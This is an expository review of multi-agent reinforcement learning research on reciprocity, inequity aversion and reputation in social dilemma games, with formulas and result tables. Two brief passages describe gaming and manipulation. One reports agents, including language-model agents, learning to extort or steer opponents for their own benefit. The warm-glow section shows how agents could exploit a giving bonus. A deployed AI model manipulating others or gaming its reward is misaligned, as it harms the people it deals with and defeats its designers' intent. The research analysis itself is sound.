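Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent together. An "innovator" learns only from the ordinary reward. An "imitator" also receives an intrinsic reward for being as nice as the innovator has recently been:

intrinsic reward = −(N of the imitator − N of the innovator)²

N is a running total of how nice an agent's actions have been, with older actions counting less. The program rescales the intrinsic reward so it makes up a fixed share of the imitator's total reward.

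In Cleanup, Eccles and colleagues put one innovator with four imitators. The imitators receive the same penalty for being too nice as for not being nice enough, so they have a reason to stop cleaning when the innovator stops. If the innovator stays in the orchard, the imitators soon do the same and the apples stop growing, so a selfish innovator can gain by cleaning. The penalty used in the small games, for defecting on a cooperator, gave agents no reason to answer defection with defection.

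In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand. An agent in Cleanup scored 1 for each piece of waste it removed, and an agent in Harvest scored more for picking an apple that had other apples nearby. In the other version, a neural network learned how much each of the innovator's actions raised the imitator's expected future reward, compared with what the innovator usually did in the same situation. The imitator used the same network to score its own actions. Sharing the network works only if the two agents have the same possible actions, observations and payoffs.

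Both versions earned far more than selfish agents in Cleanup. The innovator occasionally went to clean, and several imitators followed. In Harvest, selfish agents stripped the orchard so fast that the average apple was picked only a tenth of the way through the episode. Groups with imitators collapsed in the same way early in training but then recovered, and those using the hand-written measure recovered sooner and more fully.

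Two checks show that the cooperation depended on imitators reciprocating the innovator's behaviour. In the first, imitators that copied the innovator's general policy, with no reward for matching its niceness, did no better in Cleanup than selfish agents. That kind of copying builds up over many episodes, so imitators don't reciprocate the innovator's behaviour within the same episode. In the second, Eccles and colleagues let several copies of a trained innovator continue learning without any imitators. With no imitators to follow their example, the copies no longer gained by cleaning, so they soon cleaned less and their returns fell.

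Like the economists' models of intentions, the learned measure of niceness scores an action by its expected effect rather than its actual outcome. But it compares the action with what the partner usually does, so a completely dependable helper scores about zero. Rabin's model instead compares it with the other outcomes the partner could have chosen, so a partner who could have given nothing but always gives half counts as kind every time.

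The scores in a simpler game fit this reading. In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours on a small grid. Any coin is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. After training, the network gave an average score of −0.35 for taking a coin of the other player's colour and almost exactly zero for taking one of the player's own. It had learned to score harm negatively, but it gave no credit for leaving the other player's coins alone because that had become normal.

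### Keeping an account of favours and injuries

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built agents called Reciprocators, which keep a running balance with each partner. Their basic quantity is influence: how much an agent's action changes another agent's expected future reward, compared with what the first agent usually does. After each step, the balance changes as follows:

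new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the partner

The Reciprocator adds this to its ordinary reward:

intrinsic reward = old balance × Reciprocator's influence on the partner

The product is positive if the Reciprocator helps a partner to which it owes a favour, or hurts one that owes it something.

Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, that both players have been cooperating about half the time, and that only immediate payoffs matter. Cooperation then gives the partner 1 more than expected, and defection gives 1 less. In the first round, the Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects. The balance moves from 0 to 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, because the Reciprocator received 1 less than expected and gave 1 more. In the second round, the Reciprocator gets an extra reward of −2 × −1 = 2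 if it defects and −2 × 1 = −2 if it cooperates. If it defects while the partner cooperates, the balance returns to −2 + 1 + 1 = 0.

If both defect in the second round, however, the balance stays at −2 and the Reciprocator can earn another 2 by defecting in the third. In this example, the Reciprocator gets extra reward from continued mutual defection but none from mutual cooperation when the balance is zero. The extra reward doesn't last forever, because the agents come to expect defection, and an expected action has no influence under this definition.

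The same feature becomes a drawback when a partner cooperates reliably. Zhou and colleagues paired a Reciprocator with an ordinary selfish learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and saw the Reciprocator's cooperation rise and fall in cycles. They explain that the Reciprocator first taught its partner to cooperate. Once the partner did so reliably, its cooperation no longer counted as a favour, so the ordinary reward took over and the Reciprocator began to exploit the partner. The partner then defected more often, which made its moves influential again and brought the Reciprocator back to cooperation. In Rabin's model, the partner's reliable cooperation would still have counted as kind.

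The agents still did well on average. In this game mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. These are some of the results from a tournament in which the agents learned from the exact expected payoffs instead of from sampled games:

| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner with selfish learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator with selfish learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
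| Reciprocator with M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| Selfish learner with M-FOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |

An agent that can influence its partner's learning isn't necessarily cooperative. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which learns over many training runs how to steer an opponent's learning, exploited the selfish learner heavily but the Reciprocator only a little. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, describes how M-FOS independently arrived at an extortion strategy that game theorists had identified only recently. The other player does best by giving in to it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models can also learn to steer opponents. They did so for their own benefit in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and for mutual benefit in a stag hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma.

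Reciprocators need a lot of information. Zhou and colleagues let them see the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards. A reciprocator also has to update its estimate of a partner's usual behaviour slowly. If the estimate followed the latest episode, a partner could make bad behaviour the new standard by behaving badly for a short time.

### Switching between two policies

A designer can also leave the reward alone and program the reciprocity. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, extended tit-for-tat to games where nobody has labelled any move as cooperation. They trained agents in pairs under two rewards. Agents that learned from their own reward produced a defecting policy, and agents that learned from the sum of both rewards produced a cooperative one. In the actual game, against an unfamiliar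 partner, the agent does the following:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's actions, it simulates the rest of the game twice, once from that action and once from the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen. The difference in the partner's reward is what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds this gain to a running debit.
4. When the debit passes a threshold, it plays the defecting policy for long enough to cost the partner more than the debit. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

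The table shows the results in Coins. The second column gives the agent's payoff with a partner of its own kind. The third gives its payoff against a defector minus what a defector would have earned in its place, so a large negative number means the agent is easy to exploit. The last shows how much more a partner earns by always cooperating with the agent than by always defecting.

| Strategy | With its own kind | Against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
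|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Switching | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the switching strategy makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner. It does so more sharply than Eccles and colleagues' imitators, which did better than selfish agents in Coins but didn't come close to full cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think the difference arises because a sudden change of policy is easier to learn from than a gradual change in niceness.

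The Grim strategy cooperates until its partner takes any action that Grim's own cooperative policy would not have taken, and then defects for the rest of the game. There are many harmless ways to walk to a coin, so Grim starts defecting almost at once, and two Grim agents earn no more than two defectors. The switching agent does not have this problem because a harmless detour adds nothing to the debit.

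Lerer and Peysakhovich also let a new selfish agent learn Coins against a fixed partner. The agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but to cooperate with one that reciprocated. They couldn't repeat this in their other game, based on the video game Pong, because the learning algorithm was unstable there.

The strategy returns to cooperation after every punishment, so in an endless game a defector can exploit it repeatedly, although the defector loses more than it gains each time. The debit counts only the partner's gain, not the agent's loss, so a partner that gave up reward to hurt the agent would have a negative debit and escape punishment. In the economists' models, this would be the clearest case of unkindness. The rule also treats punishment like any other defection, so if one switching agent punishes another by mistake, the other may punish it in return. The score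 of 63 in the table, compared with 68 for pure cooperators, suggests that this was rare or brief in Coins.

### Judging a partner by results

Simulating the game after every move is slow, and an agent can't do it at all if it doesn't see what its partner did. In Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, the same two researchers replace the debit with something every agent knows, its own reward so far. The agent cooperates while its total is above a threshold and defects while it is below:

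threshold = (1 − α) · total if both cooperate + α · total if the partner defects

Both totals come from simulated games and grow as the game goes on. For the first, the designer uses a low value, such as the 10th percentile of cooperative games, so that ordinary bad luck doesn't trigger punishment. The α here sets leniency and is unrelated to envy. If the low value is 100 at some point in the game, the average total with a defector is 40, and α is 0.05, the threshold is 97.

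Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in games where average rewards converge, the agent eventually cooperates fully with a cooperative partner. They also prove that, in these games, a partner who keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold earns less than it would have by cooperating. A partner can end a punishment early by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to apologizing with flowers.

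One test of the strategy was a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. An agent can catch a young fish for a reward of 1, or leave it to swim across and mature, which makes it worth 3 to the other agent. Agents using the strategy left young fish for cooperative partners and soon stopped doing so for defectors, though they saw only how many mature fish arrived.

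The rule fails when an agent can infer little about the other player's behaviour from results. In the version of Pong that the two researchers used, a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2, so the players do best jointly by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. In a risky version, the other player loses 20 with a probability of 10% and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is the same, but an agent can concede many points before it loses any reward.

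| Game | Strategy | With its own kind | Against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Judges by own reward | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | Judges by expected effects | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Judges by own reward | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | Judges by expected effects | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the rule that needs less computation does as well as the one that estimates the expected effects of actions. In the risky version, the simpler rule is much easier to exploit, and its partner now earns 5.7 more by defecting. The agent that estimates expected effects still responds in time, because the expected effect of scoring is the same in both games. However, it does worse when paired with another agent of the same type, probably because errors in its estimates lead it to punish partners that have not defected.

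Peysakhovich and Lerer call the second strategy intention-based. They illustrate the difference with a game in which one player divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an equal split and one that usually gives an unequal split. If the player chooses the first die but rolls an unequal split, an agent that judges by results blames the player, while an agent that judges by expected effects looks at which die the player chose.

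The debit is closer to a measure of intention than a payoff is, but it leaves out the actor's beliefs, which are central to the models of Rabin and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger. The switching agent uses its own estimate of the consequences, so it cannot distinguish a partner that misjudged the effect of a move from one that meant harm. The strategy does preserve the theory's treatment of cases where every available action would have hurt the agent. The cooperative policy would also have chosen a harmful action, so the debit stays at zero.

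The cruder rule isn't clearly a worse model of people. In the dice game, people react strongly to how the die lands, more than a purely strategic player should. But Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's ultimatum games showed that people also respond to intentions when the payoffs are fixed, so neither agent matches human behavior.

Both strategies require the designer to know the partner's reward during training, in order to produce the cooperative policy. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid this by having the agent imagine itself in its partner's place. The agent learns to estimate the total reward that each pair of actions will bring it. It also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its own actions. It then swaps the two roles in its own estimate and uses the result as a stand-in for the partner's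 reward:

cooperative value = own value + weight · own value with the roles swapped

A second, hostile policy subtracts the last term instead of adding it, and the agent switches between the two policies depending on how cooperative its partner has been. This design comes closest to the economists' formulas for reciprocity, in which a player values a partner's payoff positively if the partner has been kind and negatively if the partner has been unkind. But the prediction covers only the partner's future actions, not what the partner expected or meant.

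Morri and colleagues report that one switching agent led standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The tests included a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a reduced version of Cleanup. The method needs two players with the same actions and the same kind of dilemma, though their payoffs can differ in size. With more players, the agent would have to identify which player defected and punish that player.

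### Reciprocity that nobody rewarded

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) gave agents random stakes in one another's rewards in each training episode, without rewarding or programming reciprocity itself. An agent might receive 70% of its own reward and 30% of its partner's in one episode, and only its own in the next. Each agent saw a noisy version of these stakes and knew how noisy it was. The noise level varied independently between agents, so one might know that the two were allies while the other could only guess. In the tests, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, and the agents played the original game for their own reward.

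The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

During training, each episode had a 10% chance of ending after each round. In the tests, the agents played exactly 10 rounds and remembered what had happened earlier. Agents trained without the random stakes learned to defect against each other, while those trained with them learned to cooperate.

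Unconditional altruists would also have cooperated, so Baker tested the agents with a partner that always defected and with one that always cooperated. The agents defected more often against the defector, which shows that they responded to their partner's behavior. They learned to cooperate sooner when the stakes were more uncertain in training, and their reciprocity was less stable without any uncertainty. Baker also found that agents needed to differ in what they knew and to play against earlier versions of one another.

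In one set of runs, Baker varied how evenly teammates shared their rewards. Reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared everything equally and knew it for certain, probably because they had little reason to watch what their partners did. Cooperating always lowers a player's own reward by 2 and raises the other's by 4, so an agent with at least a third of its stake in its partner's reward does better by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Equal sharing meets that threshold, so an agent that knows who shares with it can always cooperate with teammates and defect against strangers. In the tests nobody shares, so such an agent defects.

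Because agents are uncertain whether a partner has a stake in their reward, they have a reason to watch how it behaves. A partner that cooperates probably has such a stake, and so is likely to go on cooperating. The agents learn to make this inference rather than to judge whether a particular act was kind. In the tests the inference is wrong, since no partner has any stake in their reward, but the agents still respond as they learned to in training. Their reciprocity is therefore a learned policy rather than a preference. Baker tested the agents without letting them adapt to selfish partners, and Eccles and colleagues' innovators lost their cooperative habits when they went on learning without imitators.

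The standard for success in these runs was also low. Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time in a game against the defector than in a game against the cooperator, so an agent could qualify while still letting a defector exploit it in most rounds. Baker also warns that two agents playing something like tit-for-tat can fall into endless defection after a single mistake, but reports no test of how often this happens.

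The method also worked in Cleanup and Harvest without changes. In Oasis, a harder world, three agents compete for food that can support only two. With enough uncertainty in training, two of them formed a lasting alliance and kept the third away from the food. The excluded agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. There were fewer deaths in total than among selfish agents, whose deaths were spread more evenly.

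### Reputations and how agents judge them

Baker's agents could also learn from games they only watched. In groups of three, two agents at a time played the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. When Baker kept one agent out until the last round, it usually defected against a partner it had seen defect and cooperated with one it had seen cooperate. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned this. In a longer test, Baker examined whether an agent would stay loyal to an earlier cooperative partner after meeting a defector. The results were inconsistent, but in some runs agents cooperated up to 60% more with the old partner.

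If agents rely on reputations, the rule for assigning them matters. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) held this rule fixed while 50 Q-learners learned when to help each other. The learners were split into a majority group of 45 and a minority group of 5. In each interaction, one agent could give up 1 unit of payoff so that another received 10. The agent making this choice saw whether the recipient had a good or bad reputation and whether the two belonged to the same group.

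Under a rule called stern judging, it is good to help someone good or refuse someone bad, and bad to do the reverse. The learners cooperated at high levels under this rule, and the two groups earned similar amounts. When the researchers kept stern judging within groups but judged dealings between groups only by whether the agent helped, some populations also learned to cooperate fairly, but in others only the majority benefited.

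Unlike the switching strategy, stern judging distinguishes a justified refusal from an unprovoked one. Economists base a similar distinction on intentions, but stern judging bases it on the recipient's reputation. An agent that refuses to help a bad recipient therefore earns a good reputation even if it acted out of greed. The rule also needs someone to label every act as helping or refusing, which is easy in this game but hard in a world like Cleanup.

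### A comparison with people in Cleanup

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, supplied that label by hand and then compared the agents with people. Their intrinsic reward has the same shape as Fehr and Schmidt's formula but compares contributions instead of payoffs:

intrinsic reward = −α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

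Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group average. Each agent's α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and its β was between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for cleaning less than average was about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount.

In London, 120 human participants played Cleanup for money in groups of five. Each group played seven rounds in which every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had cleaned. They also played seven anonymous rounds, in which the other players all looked alike and each player could see only their own contribution. The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition, and in the anonymous condition they added heavy noise to the agents' information about one another's cleaning.

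When they could identify one another, people and agents both cleaned more and earned more. Both also took turns at the river more and kept less to separate territories. Groups that took turns more earned more.

People and agents both cleaned less when anonymous, but this is weak evidence for the model. The agents' social reward depends on knowing what others have contributed, and the anonymous condition scrambles that information, so a drop in cleaning is close to guaranteed. Also, only the direction of the change can be compared, because the human version had faster-growing apples, different pollution and episodes of 2,000 steps instead of 1,000.

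Turn-taking is a better test because the reward has no term for it. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, return to the same data and suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than having each agent clean its own stretch of river. When a cleaner comes back to the orchard, the apples soon begin to thin out, and the others can learn to go and clean when it returns. Five agents moving at random are very unlikely to stay in separate stretches long enough to learn that this works. If this explanation is right, another reward that gets agents to clean might also produce turn-taking.

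The 2025 paper also argues that anonymity should not affect inequity-averse agents, agents with a preferred split or Eccles and colleagues' imitators, because none of them needs to know who did what. The paper doesn't test any of these agents. The argument is least convincing for the imitators, because they have to follow one particular agent's behaviour to match it.

The reward may not represent a wish for a good reputation, either. Hughes and colleagues base it on competitive altruism, the idea that people try to appear more generous than their peers. But the formula slightly penalizes an agent for cleaning more than average, and it penalizes no one if nobody cleans. It describes conformity, combined with a strong dislike of cleaning less than average, at least as well. The formula also ignores why others contributed. It compares an agent only with the group's average, so the agent can't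 use it to treat a generous partner differently from a lazy one.

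## Failures under strong weights, unequal agents and limited information

An inequity-averse agent gains from anything that narrows a gap, whether the poorer agent earns more or the richer one loses. With smoothed rewards, a gap also narrows if everyone stops earning. If smoothed rewards fade by 3.5% per step, a gap of 6 falls to 3 in about 20 steps without anyone picking an apple.

### Agents' weights and human weights

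Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Wang and colleagues point out that these weights came from a grid search, in which researchers train agents with many combinations of settings and keep the best. The weights work in Cleanup and Harvest, but they don't come from human data.

| | α (being behind) | β (being ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, strongest results | 5 | 0.05 |
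| *Fairness over Equality*, Harvest | 3 | 0.05 |
| *Fairness over Equality*, Coins | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Average person, from Nunnari and Pozzi | 0.467 | 0.331 |

In the first and last rows, the agents' envy weight is about 11 times that of people, and their guilt weight is less than a sixth of people's. These ratios are misleading because smoothing penalizes an agent for the same lead on many steps, whereas a player in a one-off game incurs the penalty once.

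Suppose an agent that is ahead of everyone picks another apple. After k steps, the apple still adds (γλ)ᵏ to the agent's lead, and the agent discounts that step's penalty by a further γᵏ. The total penalty for one apple is therefore

β · [1 + γ²λ + (γ²λ)² + …] = β / (1 − γ²λ)

The 2018 paper doesn't give a value for λ. With illustrative values of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975, the total penalty is about 22.5 times β. At β = 0.05, an apple worth 1 brings the agent a penalty of about 1.13, which is above the limit of 1 at which Fehr and Schmidt's players start to burn money. If a designer copied the human average β of 0.331, the penalty would be about 7.5 per apple. To match the human penalty in total, the designer would need a β of about 0.015.

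The result depends heavily on λ. At 0.9, the value in *Fairness over Equality*, the multiple is only 8.5, and a β of 0.05 reduces the agent's reward by 0.42 per apple. The calculation also assumes that the agent stays ahead of everyone until the apple has faded. An agent that is ahead of only two of the four others loses half as much. Either the lower λ or being ahead of fewer agents could explain why Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents kept eating.

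The weights also determine when an agent gains by firing the beam. Take a group of five in which four agents are level and the fifth is ahead by L apples. If one of the four hits the leader, the shooter loses 1 and falls 1 behind its three equals. The leader loses 50, which puts it 49 − L behind the shooter. Counting only the step on which the shot happens, firing is better than doing nothing if

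αL/4 > 1 + 3α/4 + β(49 − L)/4

or, rearranged, if L > (4 + 3α + 49β) / (α + β).

With α = 5 and β = 0.05, firing raises the shooter's reward once the target leads by about 4 apples. With the human averages, the target must lead by about 27. The higher guilt parameter, β, accounts for much of the difference. The beam takes far more than is needed to close the gap, so the shooter ends up well ahead of its target, and a higher β penalizes that lead more. With the human α and no guilt, the threshold would be about 12.

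A lead of 27 is also very hard to build when rewards fade. With the same γ and λ as before, an agent that picks one more apple than the others every seven steps stays about 4 ahead. To stay 27 ahead, it would have to pick an extra apple on nearly every step. Counting the penalties on later steps too lowers the two thresholds to about 3.5 and 22. Agents with average human weights would therefore almost never fire out of envy, and the policing that saved the apples in Harvest probably depended on much more envy than most people have.

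### Agents that stop earning

In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, agents with a strong penalty for being ahead harvested nothing in any of the three runs used to choose the settings. Because the stronger penalties failed, the researchers chose a weak one, which produced the collective return of 964 for inequity aversion.

The total penalty explains how a group can get stuck like this. When nobody has eaten any apples, there are no gaps. The first agent to eat is ahead of everyone, and if the total penalty is above 1, it loses more than it gains. Each agent then does best by not eating as long as the others don't eat. If all the agents ate at the same rate, there would be no gaps and everyone would be better off, but no single agent can make that happen.

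In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents collected 820 apples in groups of three and 964 in groups of five, but only 345 in groups of seven, where selfish agents collected 313. Mohamed and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that larger groups do worse because each agent has more others to fall behind. That can't be the reason in Cleanup, because α, the weight on falling behind, was zero for the agents in groups of three and seven.

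In Harvest, groups of seven inequity-averse agents had an average collective return of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Only the beam can make the total negative. The average comes from eight runs, and its 95% interval is plus or minus 4,576, or 2.36 times the average. Eight runs always give that ratio when seven are zero and one is a large number. The results therefore closely match seven runs that ended near zero and one that ended at about −15,500, which would take some 300 hits per episode. Agents probably almost stopped harvesting in most runs and hit each other hundreds of times per episode in only one.

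Such a run may not require envy. One type of benevolent agent, which gained from others' rewards but had to estimate them, averaged −1,604 in Harvest, with a similarly wide interval.

Policing destroys reward even when it works, as the fines in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest groups showed. Each hit removes 51 apples' worth of reward, so it benefits the group only if it saves more than that. The formula doesn't discourage this waste, because the shooter loses only 1 itself and benefits from the leader's loss of 50 until the leader has fallen behind.

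Mohamed and colleagues' look-ahead, which gives agents credit for apples they are about to get, repaired inequity aversion in Cleanup but helped much less in Harvest. In Harvest, agents with the look-ahead collected 271 apples, slightly more than selfish agents did, and the poorest got almost nothing. These agents also had a weaker penalty for being behind, so they had little reason to fire.

### Large harvests that a few agents eat

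A designer can avoid both problems by dropping the comparison and rewarding agents for what others earn. But when Mohamed and colleagues did this in Cleanup, the poorest agent got nothing in groups of three and seven, just as in groups of five:

| Group size | Collective return | Individual returns, highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010 | 585, 425, 0 |
| 7 | 2,609 | 568, 555, 545, 541, 401, 0, 0 |

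In Harvest, one benevolent agent took about 560 of the group's 657 apples.

McKee and colleagues' uniformly altruistic populations had split into helpers and eaters in the same way. In Cleanup, the median agent in their uniform populations earned 4.2, compared with 14.4 in the mixed ones. (The first figure also covers the selfish and equality-minded populations.)

Benevolence by itself gives agents no reason to share the cleaning. An agent's reward rises by the same amount whichever other agent eats an apple, so a group that takes turns cleaning the river scores no higher than one with permanent cleaners. In Mohamed and colleagues' runs, the roles formed within the first two million of five million training steps and didn't change afterwards.

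Part of the problem is how researchers choose their settings. McKee and colleagues picked the weight that gave the highest collective return, which ignores how the agents divide it. Mohamed and colleagues chose settings by collective return and also by Nash welfare, a geometric average that is close to zero if any agent has nothing. In Cleanup with five agents, the group chosen by collective return collected 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. The group chosen by Nash welfare collected 1,353 apples, about 4% fewer, but divided them almost equally and had a Nash welfare of 270. In Harvest, however, the highest Nash welfare came from agents that ignored one another completely, so a high score there isn't evidence of a social preference.

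Mohamed and colleagues also tried keeping the reward the same and changing how agents learn from it. A policy-gradient learner ordinarily makes an action more likely if things then go better than expected for itself. In their version, the action also gets credit if things go better than expected for the others. Benevolent agents trained this way collected 1,286 apples in Cleanup, and the poorest got 83 instead of nothing. In Harvest, they collected 416, about twice as many as selfish agents, and on average ate them four times later in the episode. But in Cleanup the two poorest agents still did 89% of the cleaning.

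With the same change, inequity-averse agents still did no better than selfish ones in Harvest. Being ahead only moved credit from the agent's own results to those of others. It never lowered the agent's reward, so the agent had no penalty to avoid.

### Who pays in the next episode

Some jobs can't be shared within a single episode. In a game called Escape Room, a door opens only if enough agents pull a lever on the same step. With five agents, three have to pull. Each of them loses 1, and every agent at the door then gets 10. The best possible total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door.

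Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents reached 17, but the same three agents paid in every episode. The formula compares smoothed rewards, which reset to zero at the start of each episode, so the agents had no record of who had paid in the previous one.

To fix this, each agent tracked everyone's average return over roughly the last 100 episodes, and the program reduced the reward of an agent that had been ahead. Groups of five inequity-averse agents then shared the lever in all eight runs. The poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1.

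The total fell to about 13 out of 17 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, independently of the others, so exactly three of the five pulled it only 18% of the time. Better information about who had pulled it before didn't help.

The ledger also had to start later in training. When it applied from the beginning, it penalized the first agent to earn anything, and cooperation never developed. In Cleanup, none of the 24 ledger settings tested gave a clear improvement.

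### Paying for gifts that help nobody

Warm glow would probably fail in a different way, though this is an argument from the formula and not an experimental result.

An agent in Cleanup that gets a bonus for each piece of waste it removes has an incentive to keep cleaning a river that is already clean enough. New waste appears on about half of all steps, which allows roughly 500 bonuses per episode. If the agent could pollute the river, it would also gain by polluting it and cleaning it up again.

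The problem is worse where agents can give each other apples. Two agents that receive a bonus for giving can pass a single apple back and forth. The giver loses 1 and gets it back on the next step, so its net loss is only 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. Any bonus above 0.01 more than offsets this loss. After 1,000 steps, the two agents have collected 1,000 bonuses between them and still have one apple.

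An altruist gains nothing from this exchange, since it doesn't make either agent richer. Crumpler and Grossman's experiment suggests that people may gain something from such gifts. But their participants made the choice only once, whereas an agent can repeat a useless gift as long as it earns the bonus. A designer could limit the bonus to gifts that leave the recipient better off in the end, but the reward would then be close to ordinary altruism.

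### Unequal pay and unequal abilities

In most of the worlds so far, an apple is worth the same to everyone, so an agent with more reward has usually taken more apples. *Fairness over Equality* varies the value of an apple in one version of Harvest, where five agents get 0.5 for each apple and five get 1.5. The beam in this version removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

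With inequity aversion, the low-paid agents stopped moving and the high-paid agents collected the remaining apples. With the paper's settings (α = 3 and λ = 0.9), a low-paid agent that picks apples as often as the high-paid ones receives a penalty for being behind that is about 30 times what it earns. To draw level, it would have to pick three times as many apples as they do.

Agents given McKee and colleagues' reward with a target of 45°, an equal split, failed differently. Low-paid and high-paid agents fired equally often, but the high-paid ones spent more time out of the game. The researchers infer that the low-paid agents were targeting the high-paid ones. Removing a richer agent moves the split closer to 45° without producing any apples.

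A prisoner's dilemma in the same paper shows what is wrong with comparing raw rewards. The payoffs are years in prison, and the second player has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the first player cooperates and the second defects, the first gets three years and the second gets five. An inequity-averse first player then incurs a guilt penalty for being ahead of the player who has just exploited it.

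The researchers' main remedy is to measure each agent against its own record:

rescaled e = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

With the prisoners' sentences, this idea gives the exploited player a score of 0, its worst possible result, and the defector a score of 1. Each agent also had its own multiplier for the social weights, so that agents with more influence over the others had a stronger social preference. In Harvest, the multiplier was 4 for low-paid agents and 6 for high-paid ones.

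With these changes, both types of agent took part in the harvest, fired less and spent similar amounts of time out of the game. In a version of Coins with unequal pay, selfish learners took every coin they could and earned about zero on average. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, though less with the better-paid agent. The revised version led both agents to collect only their own coins. When pay was equal but half of the agents in Harvest had a wider beam, ordinary inequity aversion raised returns but widened the gap between the two types, and the revised version helped there too.

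The researchers tested their changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. Rescaling corrects for differences in reward between agents, but it could also hide exploitation, which these tests wouldn't detect. An agent that has never had more than 2 apples gets a score of 1 when it has 2, the same as an agent that has 40 and has never had more. If others have always kept an agent away from the apples, its score will still look normal.

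Rescaling does fix another flaw in the preferred-split reward, which appears when fines push rewards below zero. The formula gives the same angle, −45°, when an agent has 5 and the others have −5 (a selfish outcome) and when the agent has −5 and the others have 5 (a very generous one). If everyone has −5, the angle is 45°, so a group whose members have all fined one another equally counts as perfectly fair.

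Mohamed and colleagues ran a milder test in Cleanup, where two of five agents received a reward of 2 per apple and the others received 1. None of their methods adjusted for this difference. Both kinds of agent ate about the same number of apples, so the two with the higher reward per apple earned about twice as much in total. The fairness of that result depends on whether the designer wants equal apples or equal rewards, which the inequity aversion formula doesn't determine.

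### Judging others from limited information

Hughes and colleagues' reward and Wei and colleagues' forward-looking reward both depend on the other agents' payoffs, which an agent usually can't see outside a simulation.

In *Fairness over Equality*, an agent learns the current scores of the agents it can see, and they pass on their most recent information about the others. The revised agents in Harvest did well with this local information. But the method assumes that agents report their scores honestly. A greedy agent surrounded by envious ones would do better to report a low score.

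Mohamed and colleagues let agents estimate one another's rewards instead. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then predicts the others' rewards in the same way. If eating an apple gave it a reward of 1, it predicts that the others also get 1 for eating an apple. During training, it has access to the other agents' observations and actions but not their rewards.

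The inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead that did so well in Cleanup used these estimates, but they could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted every agent to a 15-by-15 window, the size that Hughes and colleagues had used, the method collapsed:

| Agents in Cleanup with a 15-by-15 view | Collective return |
|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards, look-ahead | 0 |
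| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards, no look-ahead | 111 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards, look-ahead | 0 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards, no look-ahead | 573 |
| Benevolence through the learning rule, estimated rewards | about 1,280 |

The problem was the look-ahead, as the reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. To judge another agent's prospects, an agent estimates the future reward it would expect in that agent's position. With a small window, the other agent may see a part of the map that the first agent hasn't learned to value from that position. The estimate is then wrong, and an agent penalized for being ahead responds to a gap that doesn't exist.

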